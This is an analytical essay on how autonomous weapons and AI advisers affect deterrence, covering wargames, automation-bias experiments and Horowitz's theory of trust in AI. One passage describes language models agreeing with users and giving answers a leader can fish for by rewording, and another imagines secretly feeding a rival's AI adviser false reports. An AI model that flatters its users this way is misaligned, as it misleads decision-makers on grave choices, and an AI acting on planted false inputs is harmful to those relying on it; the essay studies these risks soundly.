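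The drone teams did respond. One planned to send fighter escorts with future drones and threatened strikes if another was shot down. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if losses mount, especially in a country with few drones. And the players were planning for a senior commander in an invented crisis, so they didn't have to consider voters and rivals as a president would. Still, after Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, Donald Trump gave much the same reason for restraint, saying, "We had nobody in the drone."

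When machines replace soldiers, their owner has less to fear from a threat to destroy them, and an opponent has less to fear from carrying it out. Leys therefore expects autonomous patrols to make crises more likely but less dangerous. Replacing soldiers with machines could also make a promise to defend an ally less believable. Schelling observed that a small American force on an ally's soil can't stop a mass invasion, but "bluntly, they can die", and their deaths would make it very hard for the United States to stay out. Leys applies this to South Korea, where robots couldn't serve the same purpose as American soldiers. RAND's game gives mixed support, since it suggested that crewed forces may deter better, but also that allies and opponents may not see replacing them as a weaker commitment.

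Sterbenz and Trager point out that autonomous weapons reduce an attacker's losses from using force abroad, but not necessarily its losses at home. How much the total falls depends on what the opponent can reach. If the usual loss of 90 consists of 30 in soldiers and equipment and 60 in damage to the attacker's own country, replacing the soldiers with machines cuts the 30 to 3 but leaves the 60 unchanged.

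| What the opponent can destroy | Threshold with a crewed force | Threshold with an uncrewed force |
|---|---|---|
| Only the attacking force | 10/40 = 0.25 | 10/13, about 0.77 |
| The force and the attacker's country | 10/100 = 0.10 | 10/73, about 0.14 |

A weak country that can only shoot at the invader's forces loses most of its power to deter by punishment, while a country that can bomb the invader's cities loses very little of it. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect strong states with autonomous weapons to threaten weak ones over smaller issues than before.

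### Which threats survive delegation?

Threatening to destroy an attacking drone force deters mainly by denial, which means convincing the attacker that the attack would fail. The owner of a thousand drones may not mind losing them, but has no reason to send them if they will all be shot down before reaching the target. Uncrewed forces may also need crewed ones beside them. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026), an Atlantic Council wargame report on long-range underwater drones in a war over Taiwan, found the drones useful but not decisive. As long as crews have to join the fight, an opponent can still threaten them.

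Threats against territory and civilians still work almost as well on the leaders who decide whether to delegate to AI, provided that those leaders care about the losses. Threats against the leaders themselves also still work, and might even sway a ruler who cares only about survival, but they can backfire. Keating notes that AI could make it easier to kill an enemy's leaders, as happened to Iran's Ali Khamenei, and that this might push Kim Jong Un or Vladimir Putin towards nuclear weapons. A ruler who expects to die in the first hour also has a reason to hand retaliation to a machine beforehand, as the designers of Perimeter understood.

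Threats are most likely to fail when they demand that a machine already in action change course immediately. A government told "Stop within a minute or we will bomb your ports" may be terrified but have no way to stop its drones in time. The same threat could work if it were made the day before, when leaders could still leave the drones switched off, or if the deadline were a week and leaders could still contact the drones.

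## Does AI advice make human leaders easier or harder to deter?

A human leader who takes AI advice can still fear death, defeat and loss of office, so threats can still work. But even a frightened leader may attack if the AI system gives them a wrong idea of the chance of punishment (p), the gain from attacking (B) or the loss if punishment follows (C).

### What AI advisers already do

American commanders made heavy use of AI in the 2026 war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data and helps identify targets. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, an American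 army corps using Maven had done with 20 people roughly the work that took a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

That advice concerned how to fight a war that leaders had already chosen. Advice on whether to start one is much harder to document, because governments keep those discussions secret. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect existing AI systems to contribute directly to such decisions soon. Their article introduces a special issue of *Cambridge Forum on AI* about AI and the decision to go to war. They cite reports that companies have tested systems for predicting an adversary's attacks, and that Scale AI has promoted a military version of Meta's language model for "understanding adversary vulnerabilities".

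*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025), another article from the special issue, compares the most advanced form of this advice to a senior analyst's work. The system takes in a broad range of data, sets out probable scenarios and may recommend a course of action.

### Moving a leader across the threshold

With the usual prize of 10 and loss of 90, a leader who counts the loss in full holds back if the chance of punishment, p, seems to be at least 0.10. Suppose the true chance is 0.20. The leader makes an estimate, reads the system's estimate, and takes a weighted average of the two. The table shows the result for two leaders with different advisers.

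| Weight on the system's estimate | Hopeful leader (own estimate 0.05, system's 0.20) | Cautious leader (own estimate 0.15, system's 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05, attacks | 0.15, holds back |
| A quarter | 0.09, attacks | 0.12, holds back |
| Half | 0.125, holds back | 0.09, attacks |
| Three quarters | 0.16, holds back | 0.06, attacks |

The hopeful leader has a good AI adviser and should trust it more, while the cautious leader has a bad one and should trust it less. So we can't tell whether trust in AI makes leaders easier to deter without knowing how good the AI's estimates are.

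### Correcting wishful thinking

An accurate AI adviser could provide much of the benefit of a calculating machine while leaving the decision to someone who fears war. Even a sceptic like Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, accepts that leaders have a long record of overrating their chances in war.

Leo Keay, whose Taiwan war simulations were discussed earlier, argues in the RUSI article that AI can help by mapping the paths a war could take, even if it can't predict how the war will end. He thinks strategic catastrophes come less from irrationality than from overconfidence in simple models of how a war will unfold. Human staffs examine a handful of scenarios, and Keay imagines groups of specialised AI models examining millions. Bethmann considered three outcomes in July 1914, and a longer list might have included more ways for Britain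 to enter the war. But adding scenarios doesn't help if they all share the same mistaken assumption.

Zatsepina reviews similar hopes, including that AI could detect threats more reliably and help leaders understand an adversary's motives and red lines. She doubts them because they depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals rarely have. That objection seems too strong for advice that stays inside one government, since a president doesn't need Moscow's trust to use AI to check their own optimism. Her point about data is harder to answer, because governments have probably kept some nuclear close calls secret, and a system that learns from the public record will have gaps its users don't know about.

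### Forecasts of an easy win

An adviser can also make a leader harder to deter without changing p. If a system forecasts a short, successful war, the leader will raise B and lower C, and may then attack despite judging the threat correctly, like the optimistic leader in an earlier example.

Renic thinks AI is likely to produce misleading forecasts because it gives more weight to what analysts can count. Military strength is fairly easy to measure, and one public index ranks 145 armed forces by equipment, money, geography and resources. Morale, will and luck also decide wars but are much harder to put into a data set. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as enemy body counts and underestimated how long North Vietnam would keep fighting. In February 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.

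People made both of those mistakes without AI, so the mistakes don't show that AI would do worse, but they suggest where its forecasts would be least reliable. A system that learned from the experts' reports in early 2022 would probably have repeated their conclusion, and a leader might have taken that as independent confirmation. Language models can also be too optimistic themselves, as GPT-5.2 was in Payne's tournament when it underestimated how far its rivals would escalate.

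Another risk is that language models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, partly because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. They also give different answers to the same question. Suppose a system's estimates of p are spread evenly between 0.06 and 0.20, and a leader who wants to attack keeps rewording the question until the answer is below 0.10. The leader has a 29% chance of getting such an answer on each attempt, and an 81% chance of getting at least one in five attempts. The average estimate, 0.13, would have deterred the leader.

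### Missing options

A commander advised by AI may never see the best alternative to an attack. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen full of structures and heat signatures. The aircraft have only minutes of fuel left, and an AI highlights one building. In effect, the software has selected an option for the commander before the commander has compared any.

Something similar could happen to a head of government. If p is 0.15 and every peaceful option on the list would leave the leader 10 worse off, the threshold is (10 + 10)/100, or 0.20, and the leader attacks. Adding a settlement that would leave the leader only 2 worse off lowers the threshold to 0.12, and the leader holds back. The threat is equally believable in both cases, but in the first the leader doesn't know of a tolerable way to comply.

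AI advice can also help by shortening a leader's list of options. According to Erskine and Miller, Karina Vold argues in the special issue that AI could improve strategic reasoning by limiting and ranking the possible courses of action, and by making up for human tiredness and emotion. For deterrence, it matters most whether the list still includes a reasonable retreat. A system that ranks options by their chance of military success would tend to leave it off.

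### Haste and blame

Faster analysis by AI can give leaders more time to think. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that detecting a missile launch sooner could reduce the pressure to decide hastily. If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and analysis takes 2 minutes instead of 10, a leader has 28 minutes left to decide instead of 20. But leaders who fear losing a fast conventional war may use the saved time to act sooner.

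AI advice could make leaders harder to deter by speeding up their decisions. A leader who receives a complete war plan from an AI within an hour may be committed before the other side has said what it will do. Threats take time to arrive. In 1914, Britain's clearer warning reached Berlin more than three weeks after Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that leaders in a crisis sometimes need to slow things down so that calmer judgment can prevail.

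Leaders may also find it easier to start a war if they can blame the AI adviser afterwards. Erskine and Miller worry that people who see AI as increasingly human will treat its recommendations as reasoned judgements and hold it responsible for the result. In an earlier example, an elected leader faced a loss of 60 to the country and a personal loss of 30. If blaming the AI halved the personal loss, the threshold would rise from 0.10 to 0.12. The excuse would have a larger effect on leaders who care less about their country's losses. For a ruler who counts only a tenth of the country's loss, the threshold would rise from 0.22 to 0.32.

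A leader who has made a public threat could use the same excuse to back down, telling voters that new forecasts had changed the outlook. If that halved an audience cost of 5, the threshold would fall from 0.15 to 0.125.

### How far do people trust an AI adviser?

Experiments on this question mostly test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

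*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was wrong in half of the conditions.

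People with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the figures measure reliance on the AI and don't show how often it led people to a wrong answer.

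Participants also applied different standards to human and AI advisers. They followed a human more often than an AI when the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was still in training. A leader who is told that a new AI system is "still being tested" may therefore be less cautious about its advice than the government expects.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets had about an 8% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18% for the comparison group. These figures adjust for differences such as skill at the task, because the cadets had done much better in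 practice rounds. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the comparison group changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

The paper suggests military education as a possible cause, but the study's design can't establish that because the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people learned a lot about AI in between.

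Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the person had already given the right answer and kept it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

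*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, provides better evidence of distrust. The researchers built a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

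A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether the participants had been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. Israeli operators in Gaza reportedly approved some AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, an experiment on individual operators could miss the main problem, because their superiors had already decided how much error to tolerate.

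Experiments on crisis decisions bear more directly on deterrence. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, examined how AI affects military decision-making. In a summary for a Cato Institute talk, Lin-Greenberg reported survey experiments in which the use of AI by either side significantly affected how American national security practitioners made decisions in a crisis. Such an effect could make a leader more or less restrained. Erskine and Miller also describe a study by Paul Lushenko of what makes American officers trust AI in strategic decisions, but trusting a hypothetical system is different from acting on its advice.

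None of these experiments had a leader read a threat, consult a language model and then decide whether to attack, but they suggest that trained people don't automatically obey a machine. This can protect them when the machine is too optimistic, but it can also lead them to reject a correct warning. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. An official who distrusts AI might similarly dismiss an accurate estimate that a rival will retaliate.

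A good record may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Leaders could therefore be most willing to trust an AI after it has judged many small incidents correctly, even if it then misjudges a big one.

A leader who reads only an AI's summaries could also miss a threat that they leave out. In an older experiment that Horowitz cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one, partly because they overlooked events that the aid hadn't flagged. Grey's hints to Germany in July 1914 were vague enough that a summary might well have dropped them.

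### Horowitz on overconfidence and distrust

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote most of these experimental studies and was a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, combines them into a broader theory in the *Texas National Security Review*. He argues that trust in a new technology tends to pass through three stages.

| Stage | How people see the technology | Historical example | Likely effect on deterrence |
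|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Better than it is | In 2003, operators of American Patriot missiles trusted a faulty identification system and hit friendly aircraft | Leaders believe a mistaken forecast that they can escape punishment |
| Trust gap | Worse than it is | Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones | Leaders ignore an accurate warning |
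| Calibration | About as good as it is | None given | Leaders rely on advice about as much as it deserves |

The last column applies his stages to deterrence by threat. Horowitz himself is mainly concerned with strategic stability, in which neither side feels pressure to strike first. He thinks AI threatens it most in the first stage, especially if enthusiasm leads people to deploy a system that still has serious flaws. Some distrust may be useful, because an officer who slightly underrates a good missile-warning system is more likely to catch a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

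Horowitz also claims that states will take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their nuclear forces could survive an attack and strike back. Suppose AI-assisted warning would save half of the missiles that a surprise attack would otherwise destroy. The share expected to survive would rise from 90% to 95% for a state with well-protected missiles, but from 20% to 60% for a state with vulnerable ones. The second state therefore has much more reason to accept the same risk of a false alarm. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would find automation more tempting than the United States does. He also thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons makes some sense, because its conventional forces are weaker than America's.

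That makes deterrence harder, because leaders with vulnerable forces already have a reason to strike first. The actor in the earlier example feared punishment even if it behaved. If a false warning from an AI raised the feared chance of that from 20% to 40%, the threshold would rise from 0.28 to (10 + 36)/100, or 0.46.

Horowitz also expects autocratic governments to take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces, because they distrust their own soldiers and want fewer people between the ruler and the weapons. But an AI adviser might help an autocrat by reporting bad news that officials have reason to hide when they fear for their jobs. That benefit would disappear if the same officials chose what data the AI received.

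He admits that there is hardly any evidence yet on how AI affects nuclear stability. What is known about the United States fits his theory reasonably well, though evidence from one country isn't enough to test a claim about how countries differ. The United States has some of the world's most secure nuclear forces, and it uses AI widely for targeting and data analysis while promising to keep people in control of nuclear decisions.

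### Can leaders learn how much to trust it?

Many contributors to the Cambridge special issue are more pessimistic, and they disagree with Horowitz mainly about whether leaders can reach his third stage. He expects education and experience to bring leaders' trust in AI into line with its performance. Müller and colleagues point out that leaders learn very little from experience when nobody can tell whether the advice was wrong. If a state launches a pre-emptive strike because an AI interpreted troop movements as preparations for an attack, the strike removes any chance of finding out whether the attack was coming.

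Even a long record would be hard to learn from. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of punishment at 5% each time, when it is really 15%. A leader who attacked ten times on that advice would still have about a 20% chance of never being punished, compared with about 60% if the adviser were right. Few leaders attack that many times, and when a leader holds back, nobody learns whether the punishment would have come.

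Müller and colleagues contrast this with secret codes, whose failures can be detected because the enemy acts on the messages it reads. In their own example, though, Japan didn't detect the failure. In 1942 American codebreakers worked out that Japan planned to attack Midway, partly because the Japanese kept using the same codeword for the island. Japan lost the battle, but a year later it still trusted its codes enough to transmit Admiral Yamamoto's full travel schedule. The Americans decrypted it and shot down his plane.

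So Horowitz's optimism seems justified for tasks such as identifying aircraft or detecting missiles, where trainers can run thousands of exercises and tell people when they were wrong. It is much less convincing for advice on whether a rival would retaliate. Leaders could get some practice with old crises whose outcomes they don't know, but a language model has probably been trained on accounts of those crises, so it would look more accurate than it is.

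Other articles in the issue are about how relying on AI affects people and institutions. Renic argues that even an accurate system could harm a leader's judgement by turning the decision into an engineering problem. In 2011, a system would probably have forecast, correctly, a quick NATO victory in Libya, but the country then fell apart politically. A leader who had asked only about the chance of winning would have set B too high.

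As Erskine and Miller summarise it, an article by Erskine and Jenny Davis warns that states relying on AI could learn less from outside criticism and so lose some respect for norms against using force. That would weaken the kind of restraint the nuclear taboo provides. Yee-Kuang Heng recommends training leaders and reorganising the bodies that advise them. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body in which designated people would take responsibility for decisions based on AI. If it worked, leaders would find it harder to blame AI for those decisions.

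Erskine and Miller also doubt that a leader will get advice from only one system. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each may use AI in its own way. They think this would add to the confusion in a nuclear crisis. But disagreement could be a useful warning. If three systems put the chance of punishment at 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20, the average is 0.12, which is enough to deter a leader with a threshold of 0.10. However, the leader might rely on the 0.04 estimate, or an official might leave the other two estimates out of the briefing.

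### Deterring a leader whose adviser is hidden

A state that wants to deter a rival has to predict how the rival's leader will interpret its threat. That is harder if the leader relies on an AI system that outsiders can't see. Suppose a threat would convince the leader that the chance of punishment is 0.25. The threatening state thinks this is more than enough, because a chance of 0.10 would deter the leader. But the leader's AI puts the chance at 0.04, and the leader gives its estimate three quarters of the weight. The combined estimate is about 0.09, so the leader attacks. To prevent the attack, the threatening state would have had to raise the leader's own estimate to 0.28, or raise the AI's.

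The signals that change an AI's estimate may differ from those that sway a leader. An angry speech might frighten a leader but have little effect on a system that mostly counts ships and aircraft. Moving ships and aircraft would affect the system's estimate, but it might also convince the leader that an attack was coming.

Some players in the CSIS crisis games wanted to send more reconnaissance aircraft and other sensors to the region but worried that the rival's AI might interpret this as preparation for war. Players who didn't know how much AI the rival used put more effort into diplomacy, to make sure their messages got through. Strategy did not differ significantly overall, but with only 29 players, the games could have detected only a very large difference.

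The CSIS study offers some reassurance about false alarms. Wars are rare, so a system that learns from past data should usually treat extra reconnaissance as routine. But the same tendency could make threats less effective. If states had carried out similar threats only 3% of the time, the system might start by estimating a 3% chance that a new threat will be carried out, and the threatening state would have to do something unusual to raise that estimate above 10%.

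Zatsepina adds that AI advisers in different countries may work from different ideas of deterrence. In Russian doctrine, deterrence continues into wartime and includes non-military measures, so a Western system might classify a Russian move meant as a warning as the first step of an attack. A Russian system might find Western restraint equally hard to interpret. Accurate translation wouldn't solve this, because the two sides would still disagree about the action's purpose.

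The problem grows when both leaders have AI advisers that the other side can't observe. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) imagined an AI adviser joining the US National Security Council during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They thought the adviser's effects might be even more significant if the United States knew its adversaries had similar technology. Each side would then have to guess how the other's AI would interpret its moves and which moves that AI had predicted it would make next.

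A state might try to influence a rival's AI adviser secretly, for example by feeding it false reports of a strong defence. That could raise the leader's estimate of p, but the reports might also make the state seem to be preparing to attack. If the rival discovered the trick, its leader would also have reason to distrust the adviser's genuine warnings.

Communicating openly would carry less risk. A government could state its threat in the same plain terms in published doctrine, in private messages and through its ambassador, so that a summary would be less likely to leave it out. It could promise just as clearly not to attack if the rival held back. It could also contact the leader directly and ask for a reply in the leader's own words, which would show whether the leader had understood the threat.
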